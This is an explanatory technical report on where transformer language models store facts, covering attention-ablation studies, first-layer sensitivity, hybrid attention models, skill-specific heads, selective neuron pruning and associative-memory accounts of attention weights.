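Removing several well-chosen attention layers often does a model little harm, but removing all of them ruins a standard transformer. Feed-forward layers, normalisation and the final scoring of tokens all work on one position at a time, so without attention no information can pass from one word to another. This would explain the failure even if attention layers stored no facts.

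### What a model can predict without attention

In "The capital of France is", the stream vector at "is" starts as the embedding of "is". Without attention, each feed-forward layer computes its output from that vector alone, so the final prediction is the same as in "My sister is" or "The price of bread is". (GPT-2 also adds a vector for each token's position, so its prediction could still differ between a third word and a fifth. LLaMA models use word order only inside attention.) Such a model can at best learn how often each token follows "is", and the same for every other token. Elhage and colleagues derived this limit for a transformer with no layers, and it still holds when feed-forward layers are added.

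A perfect table of word pairs has an average loss of

$$H_{\text{pair}}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\sum_{n}p(n\mid c)\,\ln p(n\mid c)$$

where $p(c)$ is how often the token *c* occurs and $p(n\mid c)$ is how often *n* comes straight after it. If the intact model has a loss of *L*, removing all its attention must raise the loss by at least $H_{\text{pair}}-L$ (ignoring the small help from position numbers). $H_{\text{pair}}$ depends only on the text, and *L* depends on how well the model predicts, not on which weights hold its knowledge. This minimum cost is therefore the same wherever the model stores its facts.

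Suppose a toy language has only four sentences, all equally common: "The capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence for Japan and Tokyo, Egypt and Cairo, and Peru and Lima. Each sentence requires five predictions after "The". Three of them are certain from the current word alone. The country is equally likely to be any of the four, so predicting it has an expected loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. A model that knows the capitals and can look back at the country predicts the city with certainty, so its average loss is 1.39/5 = 0.28 nats and its perplexity is 1.32.

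Suppose a feed-forward layer holds all four facts, and a single attention head copies the country to "is". The head processes France and Japan in the same way and stores nothing about capitals. If we remove it, the model can at best give each city a probability of 1/4. The average loss doubles to 0.55 nats, and perplexity rises to 1.74. If we instead keep the head and erase the four facts from the feed-forward layer, the model can again do no better than 1/4 for each city. Perplexity is 1.74 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of damage.

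Trained models contain something like a table of word pairs. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, froze the weights of several GPT-2 and Pythia models and searched for a small subset that could predict the next token from the current one alone, with all other weights set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, regardless of model size. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights gave token-by-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a real word-pair table. Removing such a subset from the full model drastically worsened its performance.

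To isolate this small predictor, Chang and Bergen had to disable most of the feed-forward weights as well as attention. Removing only attention leaves those weights active, and they process vectors that contain no context, which they never received in training. Real models therefore do worse than the word-pair limit, which is the best possible result.

### Cutting the links but keeping the attention

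Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, measured how much damage comes from this kind of unfamiliar input. They were looking for a faster way to train models across several processors, where passing each attention layer's output to the feed-forward layer in the same block takes time. To see whether trained models need that link, they compared three versions of a block. With *A* for the attention layer, *F* for the feed-forward layer and normalisation left out, the versions are

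$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intact:}\quad & X+A(X)+F\big(X+A(X)\big)\\
\text{link cut:}\quad & X+A(X)+F(X)\\
\text{attention removed:}\quad & X+F(X)
\end{aligned}$$

When the link from a block's attention layer to its feed-forward layer is cut, every attention layer still runs and adds its output to the residual stream. The feed-forward layer loses only the attention output from its own block, and still receives what all earlier attention layers added.

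In GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, removing all attention severely raised perplexity. Cutting all the links raised it much less, especially in the larger model, but still left it well above normal. Kim and colleagues then repeated the test on three larger models, one on Wikipedia text, one on program code and one on image captions. The last two columns give the rise in loss in nats, calculated from the perplexities.

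| Model | Intact | Links cut | Attention removed | Rise, links cut | Rise, attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7.39 | 892 | 5,340 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 1.80 | 37.1 | 1,485 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 25.1 | 505 | 3,996 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

Cutting the links causes between 45% and 73% of the rise in loss that comes from removing attention altogether. It deletes no weights and leaves the route between words open, so neither lost storage nor a missing route can explain that part of the rise. The most likely cause is that the feed-forward layers learned to work on a stream that already included their own block's attention output.

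Kim and colleagues trained one 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in the standard way and another without the links, so that its attention and feed-forward layers always received the same input. Their perplexities were 17.75 and 17.80. The links can therefore be essential to a model trained with them, even though a model trained without them performs almost as well. They trained each model only once, so even the difference of 0.05 may be chance.

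LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity of 5,340 is below 32,000, the perplexity of guessing uniformly from its vocabulary, so it is within the loosest limit on how much missing information can raise perplexity. But a good table of word pairs, which predicts each word from only the one before it, would probably score no more than a few hundred on Wikipedia text. The loss of information from earlier words explains the rise up to that level, and the rest occurs because the model can't make good use of even the current word.

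#### The first attention layer

Kim and colleagues also removed attention layers one at a time. In both GPT-2 models, removing the first raised perplexity far more than removing any later one. In CodeLlama-34B, perplexity rose from 1.80 to 4.56 without the first attention layer, but to an average of only 1.81 without one of the others. In LLaMA-2-7B, it rose from 7.39 to 34.37 without the first. The average they give for the other 31 layers is 4.37, which is probably a mistake, since it would mean that removing an attention layer usually improves the model a great deal.

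A small change in the first attention layer's output affected the loss 5.9 times as much as the average for later layers in LLaMA-2-7B, and 7.0 times as much in CodeLlama-34B.

The word-pair limit can't explain these results, because LLaMA-2-7B without its first attention layer still has 31 others that can carry information between words. The first layer must either do something the others don't take over or supply something they all rely on. Kim and colleagues compare its effect to the primacy effect in psychology, where first impressions weigh most, but the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

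### Models with a second route

If removing attention hurts a model because attention is the only route between words, removing it should hurt less in a model that has another route. This can be tested in hybrid models, which combine standard attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text in a fixed amount of memory and update it at every token. Qwen3.5-0.8B uses linear attention for this, and Falcon-H1-0.5B uses a similar mechanism called Mamba-2. The summary carries information forward, although a model can't look up an exact earlier word in it as reliably as with standard attention.

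Borobia and colleagues switched off each route in turn and measured perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Model | Intact | Standard attention off | Other route off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

The Falcon figures are easier to interpret. Each of the model's 36 blocks runs standard attention and Mamba-2 side by side and adds their outputs, so the researchers could silence one and leave the other and the feed-forward layer running. Silencing all the standard attention raised the model's loss by only 1.15 nats, compared with 6.6 nats for LLaMA-2-7B in the equivalent test. The models and test texts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect a gap this large if most of the usual increase in loss comes from removing the only route between words.

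The perplexities alone can't rule out that Falcon learned to store specific information in its Mamba-2 weights instead of in attention, but the exam results make this harder to believe. On MMLU, Falcon's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 22.8% without standard attention and to 22.4% without Mamba-2, when guessing would give 25%. If those scores measured how much knowledge was left, removing either component would have erased all of it. Two separate sets of weights can't each be the only place where the model keeps the same knowledge, but they can both be necessary for reading a question and choosing among its answers.

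The exam results also show that perplexity is a poor measure of some uses of attention. Without standard attention, the model still predicted ordinary text fairly well, with a perplexity of 17.7, but it did no better than guessing on MMLU and on the harder school science questions of ARC-Challenge. It solved none of 100 school mathematics problems, while the intact model solved 40%. Each test prompt included worked examples, and the model may need exact lookup to use them. The loss was smaller on HellaSwag, where accuracy fell from 51.2% to 36.9%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

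Perplexity can be high even when a route between words remains open. With Mamba-2 silenced, standard attention still connects the words in all 36 blocks, but perplexity is 295. Later layers learned to use the sum of the attention and Mamba-2 outputs, so losing the larger or more regular contribution can greatly raise perplexity even if the remaining route could in principle carry all the information.

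#### The first block in the Qwen comparison

The Qwen figures come from skipping whole blocks, 18 for linear attention and 6 for standard attention, so the 268,337 for linear attention is partly due to skipping three times as many blocks. The 18 also include the first block.

Borobia and colleagues removed the six standard-attention blocks, none of which is the first block, and perplexity was 625. For comparison, they removed six blocks at random, five times. Perplexity averaged 350 in the four draws that kept the first block and was 204,370 in the one that removed it. So removing the standard-attention blocks does somewhat more damage than removing a typical random six, but removing the first block matters far more than which kind of attention the removed blocks use.

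The researchers found that removing six random blocks from an ordinary transformer in the same family, the 24-block Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiplied its perplexity by about 640,000 on average, compared with about 5,400 for the hybrid. They suggest that in the hybrid, neighbouring blocks of the other kind partly compensate for the missing ones. That is possible, but averages like these depend heavily on how many of the random draws included the first block.

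### Why the earliest layers matter most

This also happens in much larger models. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, found that removing the first layer raised perplexity above 10,000 in models they had trained. They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where they removed whole blocks, one of the 80 at a time. After the first few layers, removing a deeper layer did more damage. When only attention is removed, the usual result is that later layers can often be removed with little effect. The results may differ because removing a block also removes its feed-forward layer.

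In Falcon-H1, the position of a silenced component matters more than its type. Silencing standard attention in the first third of the blocks lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 27.8%, and silencing Mamba-2 there lowered it to 25.5%. Silencing them in the last third lowered accuracy only to 55.3% and 53.8%, respectively. In each test, the silenced component stayed active in the other two thirds of the blocks, and the other component stayed active in all of them.

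One reason is the size of the first block's output. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, found that the stream vector in GPT-2 small becomes about 11 times as long in the first block. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the first block changes the stream by nearly twice the length of its input, while other blocks change it by about half the length of theirs. Without the first block, later layers add their outputs to a much shorter vector and can easily outweigh what it contained.

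The first block also changes what the vector represents. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from the stream at each depth to the original embeddings and to the model's final vectors. In the first block, the stream shifted sharply from describing the current token towards predicting the next one. Without this block, later layers receive descriptions of current tokens instead of the early predictions they normally process.

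#### How early errors spread

Basu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how errors grow. Let $h_t$ be the correct stream vector before block *t*, and $e_t$ the error in it. They measure the relative error and its change across a block by

$$V_t=\frac{\lVert e_t\rVert^2}{\lVert h_t\rVert^2},\qquad
\rho_t=\frac{V_{t+1}}{V_t}=\left(\frac{\lVert e_{t+1}\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert}\right)^2\left(\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_{t+1}\rVert}\right)^2$$

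If ρ is below 1, the error shrinks relative to the stream, even if the error itself grows. In the first block of GPT-2 small, a small error added to the embeddings grew about 5.5 times while the stream grew about 11 times, so ρ was about (5.5/11)² = 0.25.

They argue that damage to the first block's feed-forward layer is so harmful because the error enters after this dilution. That may be part of the explanation in GPT-2, but it doesn't work for LLaMA-2-7B, where ρ in the first block is 9.41. That block greatly amplifies incoming errors instead of diluting them, and removing it is still catastrophic. In both models, later layers depend on what the first block produces, whatever it does to errors in its input.

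### Two answers about the first block of GPT-2

Two 2026 studies of GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks, differ on whether the attention layer or the feed-forward layer in the first block is more fragile.

Salfati rounded either all the attention weights or all the feed-forward weights of a block to 2 bits, leaving four possible values for each weight. Salfati measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the damaged and intact models make the same predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. In the first block, rounding the attention weights gave a divergence of 4.7, compared with 1.1 for the feed-forward weights. In the last block, the figures were 0.80 and 0.18, but in the third to fifth blocks, rounding the feed-forward weights generally did more damage.

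Basu and colleagues compressed one kind of matrix at a time. Compressing $W_{\text{in}}$, the first of the two feed-forward matrices, in the first block alone raised perplexity from 23.0 to 459,927. Compressing any other kind of matrix in that block did far less harm, and compressing the value matrices did almost no harm.

Their method prunes a matrix by weight magnitude and then reduces it to rank 32, so that it can respond to only 32 independent directions in its input. $W_{\text{in}}$ can have a rank of up to 768, so it keeps about 4% of its possible directions. The researchers split the query, key and value matrices by head, and each resulting matrix has a rank of at most 64, so it can keep half. $W_{\text{in}}$ is also as large as all the attention matrices in the block together. The experiment therefore compared severe damage to a large matrix with milder damage to smaller ones.

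Rounding to 2 bits could bias the results in the other direction. If the four values are evenly spaced between the smallest and largest weights, a few extreme weights widen the gaps between those values and make the rounding coarser for all the other weights. Attention might look more fragile simply because its matrices contain more extreme weights, though Salfati doesn't report whether they do.

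In the feed-forward layer, the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Salfati rounded the whole layer, including $W_{\text{in}}$, and got a KL divergence of 1.1, which corresponds roughly to a threefold rise in perplexity. Reducing the rank of $W_{\text{in}}$ alone multiplied perplexity by 20,000, to 459,927. Both tests changed the same matrix in the same block of the same model, so what the matrix stores can't explain the difference. The higher perplexity is about nine times the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, so most of it must come from confident wrong predictions.

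The enormous effect of $W_{\text{in}}$ nearly disappears under a gentler pruning method. Basu and colleagues also pruned half the weights throughout GPT-2 small, selecting them by their own size and the typical size of their inputs. Perplexity was 34.6, and leaving the first block's $W_{\text{in}}$ untouched lowered it only to 32.3. In Mistral 7B, no single block was catastrophically sensitive even when they removed 90% of the weights.

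Both studies also used little text. Basu and colleagues measured the effect of each matrix on about 2,000 tokens, although they confirmed the pattern on 51,200. Salfati used 16 short samples. But more text wouldn't settle the disagreement, because attention can be more fragile under rounding even if $W_{\text{in}}$ is more fragile under a reduction in rank.

Stored content may still be part of why reducing rank is so damaging. The small word-pair predictors that Chang and Bergen isolated have more of their weights in the first feed-forward layer than in any other layer. In Pythia-1B, 82% of the predictor's weights were in feed-forward layers, and most of the rest were in value and output matrices. A feed-forward layer is also a natural place, in theory, for a table of word pairs. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) constructs a simplified two-layer transformer in which one feed-forward matrix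 holds the general word-pair frequencies and attention finds the links that depend on the current text.

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and it would be difficult to distinguish them using a matrix with only 32 directions. Compressing $W_{\text{in}}$ could therefore destroy information about which words tend to follow which. The model uses that information at every position in every text, so losing it would raise perplexity far more than losing a fact about France.

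## Heads and neurons tied to one ability

If attention layers hold specific information, removing the part that holds it should damage one ability and leave others nearly intact. Average perplexity can't show this, so a better test measures two or more abilities before and after the same removal and compares how much each one declines.

A head whose removal harms only some tasks doesn't necessarily store the information those tasks need. It may do a single job they depend on, such as finding the right line in a list, without containing any of the answers.

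### Spare heads and critical heads

The best-known early experiments on single heads are in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig set the output of one head at a time to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell. According to a review by Kadem and Zheng, Michel's team tested the 144 heads of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and found that most contributed very little. A head's average attention weight was a poor guide to its importance, since some prominent heads were dispensable and some that seemed minor were critical.

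In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Elena Voita and colleagues used training to select which heads to keep. They gave each head a switch that training could turn off and added a penalty that pushed the model to rely on fewer heads. They found that specialized heads contributed most to the model's performance and that the rest could be pruned.

A model could have a few critical heads among many spare ones because the critical heads store something important, or because they carry out a step that most predictions depend on. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, found critical heads that probably carry out such a step. They removed one head at a time from a few layers of four models and tested each altered model on 500 mathematics problems in seven subjects. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing head 3 of the first layer (they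 count heads from 0) lowered accuracy from 91% to 6% in algebra, from 49% to 7% in geometry and from 79% to 12% in prealgebra. Accuracy also collapsed in the other four subjects.

If the head stored algebra, removing it should have left geometry mostly intact. The collapse looks more like the damage from removing the whole first attention layer, whose output all the later layers rely on. Some models also have more than one such head. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing either head 3 or head 25 of the first layer left algebra accuracy at 2%, while removing any one of 21 other heads in that layer left it above 80%. The study covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the damaged models could still write ordinary sentences.

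Nguyen and colleagues also report that removing some heads improves accuracy. In their main example, removing one head from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised accuracy in counting and probability from 63% to 79%. Scores in that subject are multiples of 1/38, which implies 38 questions, so the gain is six more correct answers. They also chose this example after scoring 48 heads, and its result was among the best. Even if removing a head only changed a few answers at random, some removals would still raise accuracy substantially, so the gain is weak evidence that this head was lowering accuracy.

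### Heads that find the answer letter

Removing 16 attention layers from Mistral-7B lowered its MMLU score to the level of guessing, possibly because the model could no longer match an answer to its letter. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced this ability to particular heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

An MMLU prompt contains a question, four lettered options on separate lines, and finally the word "Answer:". At the end of each option's line, a gather head combines the option's letter and words into a summary and adds it to the residual stream. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt, where the model must answer, to the four summaries. It puts most of its weight on the right option's summary and copies information from it, including the letter, to the answer position.

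To isolate the two heads, Bick and colleagues deleted blocks from the end of the model as long as its MMLU score held up, which left 18 of the 32 blocks. They then kept only one head in each of the last two attention layers. This cut-down model still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Its score was 24.4% without the gather head and 25.6% without the aggregate head, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its average on six tests of general knowledge and common sense stayed at about 39% in all three cases.

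The cut-down model's average on those six tests is close to the roughly 33% that guessing would give. Bick and colleagues conclude that a model needs only limited knowledge to do well on MMLU. This seems doubtful, because picking the right option in dozens of academic subjects requires some knowledge of them. The six other tests compare the probabilities of complete written answers, and the model may need the 14 removed blocks to turn its knowledge into those probabilities.

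A test with made-up content shows more clearly that the two heads perform a skill. Bick and colleagues gave the model a list of words paired with arbitrary numbers, such as "scallops" with 84, and asked for the number that went with one of them. With 20 pairs, the intact model was right 85.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. The model can't have stored these pairs during training, so the heads must help it find them in the prompt.

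#### The same heads in the intact model

Bick and colleagues then used the invented lists to rank all the heads in the intact Llama-3.1-8B, and disabled the highest-ranked ones. The lists require no stored facts, so this selection doesn't favour heads that store facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Intact | 10 heads off | 20 heads off | 30 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.1 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
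| School mathematics problems | 27.3 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 45.1 | 37.7 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Finding information in web pages | 90.8 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Average of six knowledge tests | 68.5 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

Disabling 20 of the model's 1,024 heads removes 70% of its margin above guessing on MMLU, but only about a tenth of its margin on the knowledge tests. The intact model scores well above guessing on the knowledge tests, so a large loss would have been visible, which makes this better evidence than the result from the cut-down model. The MMLU score stays above guessing, so the intact model must have other ways of finding the letter. Neither head of the original pair is among the 50 highest-ranked heads that Bick and colleagues list for this model, so the two experiments may involve largely different heads.

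Disabling 20 heads also doubled perplexity, from 3.4 to 6.8, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context. Removing about 2% of the heads, chosen for a skill that needs no stored facts, can therefore raise the loss by about 0.7 nats on text that depends on context.

MMLU covers different facts from the knowledge tests, which could also explain the difference in scores. To check this, Bick and colleagues used the school science questions of ARC-Challenge in two formats. In the regular format, the model scores each possible answer by its probability. In the chat format, it gets the same questions as a conversation and has to write its answer. With 20 heads disabled, accuracy fell from 54.9% to 47.3% in the regular format and from 84.3% to 49.3% in the chat format. Both formats require the same science, so missing facts can't explain why the loss was more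 than four times as large in the chat format.

They also did the reverse, adding attention to a model that lacked it. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B in which Mamba-2 layers imitated the original layers one by one. The copy scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to the original's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with 67%. Then they replaced one layer at a time with the original. Most replacements barely changed the MMLU score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring one head of that layer raised the score to 44%, and restoring a second brought it to 50%.

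The copy already did well on the knowledge tests, so it probably knew many of the answers but could not match them to their letters. Those two heads are unlikely to have added knowledge of dozens of subjects.

### Selective pruning of neurons

These experiments show that attention heads can be tied to a skill, but they don't compare attention with feed-forward layers. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) made that comparison in *Dissecting Language Models*. They tried to remove a model's ability to predict computer code while keeping its ability to predict other text, once by removing feed-forward neurons and once by removing attention neurons inside the heads.

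Their method measures how active each neuron is on the two kinds of text. If $z_t$ is the neuron's activation at token *t* of a text with *T* tokens, and $\bar z$ is its average, the four measures of importance are

$$\begin{aligned}
I_{\text{freq}}&=\frac{\text{number of tokens with } z_t>0}{T}, & I_{\text{abs}}&=\frac1T\sum_t |z_t|,\\
I_{\text{rms}}&=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t z_t^2}, & I_{\text{std}}&=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_t (z_t-\bar z)^2}
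\end{aligned}$$

The frequency measure is how often a neuron is active. The average absolute value and the root mean square measure how far the neuron is from zero, and the standard deviation measures how much it varies. These measures are based on the observation that most neurons are at or near zero most of the time, so a large value probably carries information. The frequency measure was not used for attention neurons, which have no activation function to set negative values to zero.

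A neuron's score is its importance on the text to forget divided by its importance on the text to keep:

$$\text{score}=\frac{I(\text{forget})}{I(\text{keep})+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The next table works this out for two neurons with invented activations on four tokens of each kind of text, using the average absolute value and ignoring ε.

| Neuron | Activations on code | Activations on other text | Importance on code | Importance on other text | Score |
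|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6 |
| B | 3, 5, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Neuron B is more active on code than neuron A, but it is as active on everything else as on code, so the method removes neuron A first. The other measures give the same order. Neuron A scores 2 by frequency, 4.5 by root mean square and 3.8 by standard deviation, while neuron B scores 1 on all three.

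Pochinkov and Schoots removed the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, measured everything again in case another part of the model had taken over, and repeated this 50 times.

#### Which neurons are more specific to code

After each removal step, they measured how often the model's most likely next token was correct, on code and on general text. They defined selectivity as the largest gap between the two drops in accuracy at any step. In OPT-6.7B, for example, accuracy fell 80% on code and 20% on general text, a gap of 60 percentage points. Both drops come from the same removal, so the gap is less sensitive to the different sizes of attention and feed-forward layers than a comparison of perplexities would be.

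| Model | Largest gap, feed-forward neurons | Largest gap, attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

These results count against the claim that attention is the more specific store, at least for code in small models. If the claim were true, removing attention neurons should give the larger gap, but it gives a clearly smaller one in three of the four models, and the two gaps are practically equal in Pythia.

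These results don't establish that feed-forward layers store knowledge of programming. As Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge, a model that can no longer predict code may have lost what it knew about programming, or only its ability to handle text laid out as code. The score also uses only the size of the activations, so it can't distinguish a neuron that holds information about code from one that responds to curly brackets.

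Removal can also be more selective when the two tasks are more different. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from general text. When Pochinkov and Schoots instead tried to remove general ability while keeping code, the ranking of the measures changed, and some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than choosing at random.

#### Could dropout explain the differences?

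Unlike OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, Pythia was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes feed-forward neurons more specialised, and that adding it to attention neurons might do the same for them. They had expected the opposite, because a model that can't rely on any single neuron might spread each ability over many.

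The idea fits the feed-forward results, where Pythia has the smallest gap, but it explains the attention results less well. If dropout affected only the feed-forward neurons, Pythia's attention gap should be similar to the other models', but it is the largest of the four, 18 points above OPT's. The models also differ in their training text and other details, so four models are too few to single out one cause. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with dropout and once without.

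If dropout is the cause, the larger feed-forward gaps may not apply to many recent models, because developers now often train large language models without it. Pythia would then be the better guide, and it shows no real difference between the two kinds of neuron.

#### Attention neurons tied to toxic text

Attention neurons can still be quite specific. Pochinkov and Schoots used the same method to remove 6.5% of GPT-2 Large's attention neurons so that it would produce fewer toxic comments. The share of toxic comments among 1,000 samples fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. One behaviour nearly disappeared and general prediction hardly changed, which is the pattern we would expect from damage to a specific store, although a tendency to write insults is not a set of facts.

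Removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Llama-2-7B cut toxic comments from 1.5% to none, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. With further pruning, the model suddenly collapsed to 0% on MMLU and a perplexity above 100,000. This did not happen when only attention neurons were removed, so the researchers attribute the collapse to a few critical feed-forward neurons, possibly very active ones that affect normalisation.

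### Whole heads in newer models

Removing whole heads was much less selective than removing individual neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots compared the effects of removing feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and whole heads after 20 pruning steps. They used a more lenient measure that counts a prediction as right if the correct token is among the model's top ten and skips the 50 most common tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest gap was 38.7 for feed-forward neurons, 37.4 for attention neurons and 18.9 for whole heads. In OPT-1.3B, they were 65.6, 37.6 and 15.1. Neurons that respond mainly to code therefore seem to share heads with neurons that do other work.

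In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much more selective heads. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. Setting the outputs of five heads to zero lowered performance on the chosen ability by up to 60% but largely preserved performance on unrelated tests.

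A direct search for five such heads would remove every head in turn, keep the most damaging removal, and repeat the search four more times. In a model with 1,024 heads, this takes about 5,100 tests. Bair and colleagues instead switch off a random group of heads in each test and work out afterwards which heads were responsible, by solving

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\;\frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

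Here *y* lists the accuracies in the *M* tests, and each row of Φ has a 1 for every head that was off in that test and a 0 for the rest. $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with all heads on, and *x* holds the estimated effect of removing each head. The last term penalises nonzero effects, so most of the estimated effects are exactly zero. The method then removes the five heads with the most negative effects. It needs up to 50 times fewer tests than the direct search.

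The method assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. That assumption fails when some heads compensate for the loss of others, as in the Mary and John circuit. The method treats such interactions as noise, so it could miss heads that matter only when others are removed.

The large effect of removing five heads doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak selectivity that Pochinkov and Schoots found. They ranked heads by average activation, while Bair and colleagues ranked them by how much their removal damaged the ability, which is a more direct way to find critical heads. The studies also measured damage differently, and written solutions are more fragile than single-token predictions. Bair and colleagues also report that larger models tend to concentrate abilities in fewer heads, and the models in the earlier comparison of whole heads had under 1.5 billion parameters.

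Their results are little evidence about where facts are stored, because they deliberately chose abilities that don't depend on factual knowledge or memorisation alone. They describe the heads they found as carrying out an ability, not storing facts. The model performed poorly when they kept the heads for one ability and disabled most of the others, so the ability must also depend on other parts of the model. They also found what they call universal heads, whose removal harms many abilities at once. The critical first-layer heads in the Qwen models may be universal heads.

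Later work has tested attention heads and feed-forward neurons separately. Bair and colleagues removed only heads, and *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), a follow-up to selective pruning that includes Mistral 7B, examined only feed-forward neurons. Neither study can show whether the larger feed-forward gaps in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa also occur in newer models. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* groups the parts of models by the skills they support. It finds distinct groups, but skills are distributed across them, without the "highly localized specialization" of some biological brains. An ability can therefore depend on five heads and still be spread across much of the model, so losing the ability when those heads are removed doesn't show that they contain it.

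## How attention weights can hold facts

The link Elhage and colleagues found between "Israel" and "Knesset" shows that an attention layer can store an association. A head's output-value matrix can hold many associations because a matrix can work as an associative memory, in which multiplying the matrix by one vector returns another vector that training paired with it. Papers call these vectors the key and the value, but this report calls them the cue and the answer because attention heads already have keys and values of a different kind.

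### Four facts in a small matrix

To store one fact, write the cue *c* and the answer *v* as rows of *d* numbers and multiply every entry of *c* by every entry of *v*. The products fill a *d*-by-*d* matrix, the outer product $c^{\top}v$. To store several facts, add their outer products together:

$$W=\sum_i c_i^{\top}v_i,\qquad cW=\sum_i (c\cdot c_i)\,v_i$$

The second formula gives the result of reading the memory with a cue *c*, which is a sum of all the stored answers, each weighted by the overlap between *c* and that answer's cue. If the stored cues all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, reading with one of them gives its answer a weight of 1 and every other answer a weight of 0.

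Suppose the first three facts below go into a 3-by-3 matrix (all the numbers are invented).

| Country | Cue | Capital | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0) | Paris | (0, 1, 0) |
| Japan | (0, 1, 0) | Tokyo | (0, 0, 1) |
| Egypt | (0, 0, 1) | Cairo | (1, 0, 0) |
| Peru | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Lima | (−0.8, 0, −0.6) |

The sum of the three outer products is the left-hand matrix. Adding Peru gives the right-hand one:

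$$W_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
W_4=\begin{pmatrix}-0.64&1&-0.48\\-0.48&0&0.64\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Reading $W_3$ with the cue for France picks out its first row, (0, 1, 0), which is exactly the vector for Paris.

Peru's cue overlaps with France's by 0.8 and with Japan's by 0.6. Reading $W_4$ with it therefore returns Lima plus 0.8 times Paris plus 0.6 times Tokyo, or (−0.8, 0.8, 0). To get a prediction, we multiply this by each city's vector. Paris scores 0.8, Lima 0.64, Tokyo 0 and Cairo −0.8, so the memory gives Paris as the capital of Peru. The other three countries still get the right answer, but Paris's lead for France is much smaller. Paris scores 1 and Lima 0.8, whereas no other city scored above 0 before Peru was added.

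### Why a matrix can hold more facts than its width

In three dimensions, only three vectors can be at right angles to each other, so a fourth cue has to overlap with at least one of the others. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be tiny. The overlap between two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.014 at the width of Qwen3-14B. Each extra fact therefore adds only a little noise, and much of it cancels because it is as often positive as negative.

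Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how much noise builds up. They gave *N* cues and *N* answers random directions and compared the score of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. The right answer leads by 1 on average, and the variance of its lead is

$$\frac{2}{d}+\frac{1}{d^2}+\frac{2(N-2)}{d^2}$$

The noise therefore stays small as long as *N* is well below $d^2$, even if *N* is far above *d*. If a matrix of width 1,000 stores 10,000 facts, the standard deviation of the lead is about 0.15, so a mistake requires noise of nearly seven standard deviations. A mistake could occur in any of 100 million pairs of a fact and a possible answer, but if the noise roughly follows a normal distribution, the chance of even one is below one in a thousand. With 20,000 facts, the standard deviation is 0.2 and about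 1% of the answers are wrong. With a million, it is 1.4, which makes the memory useless.

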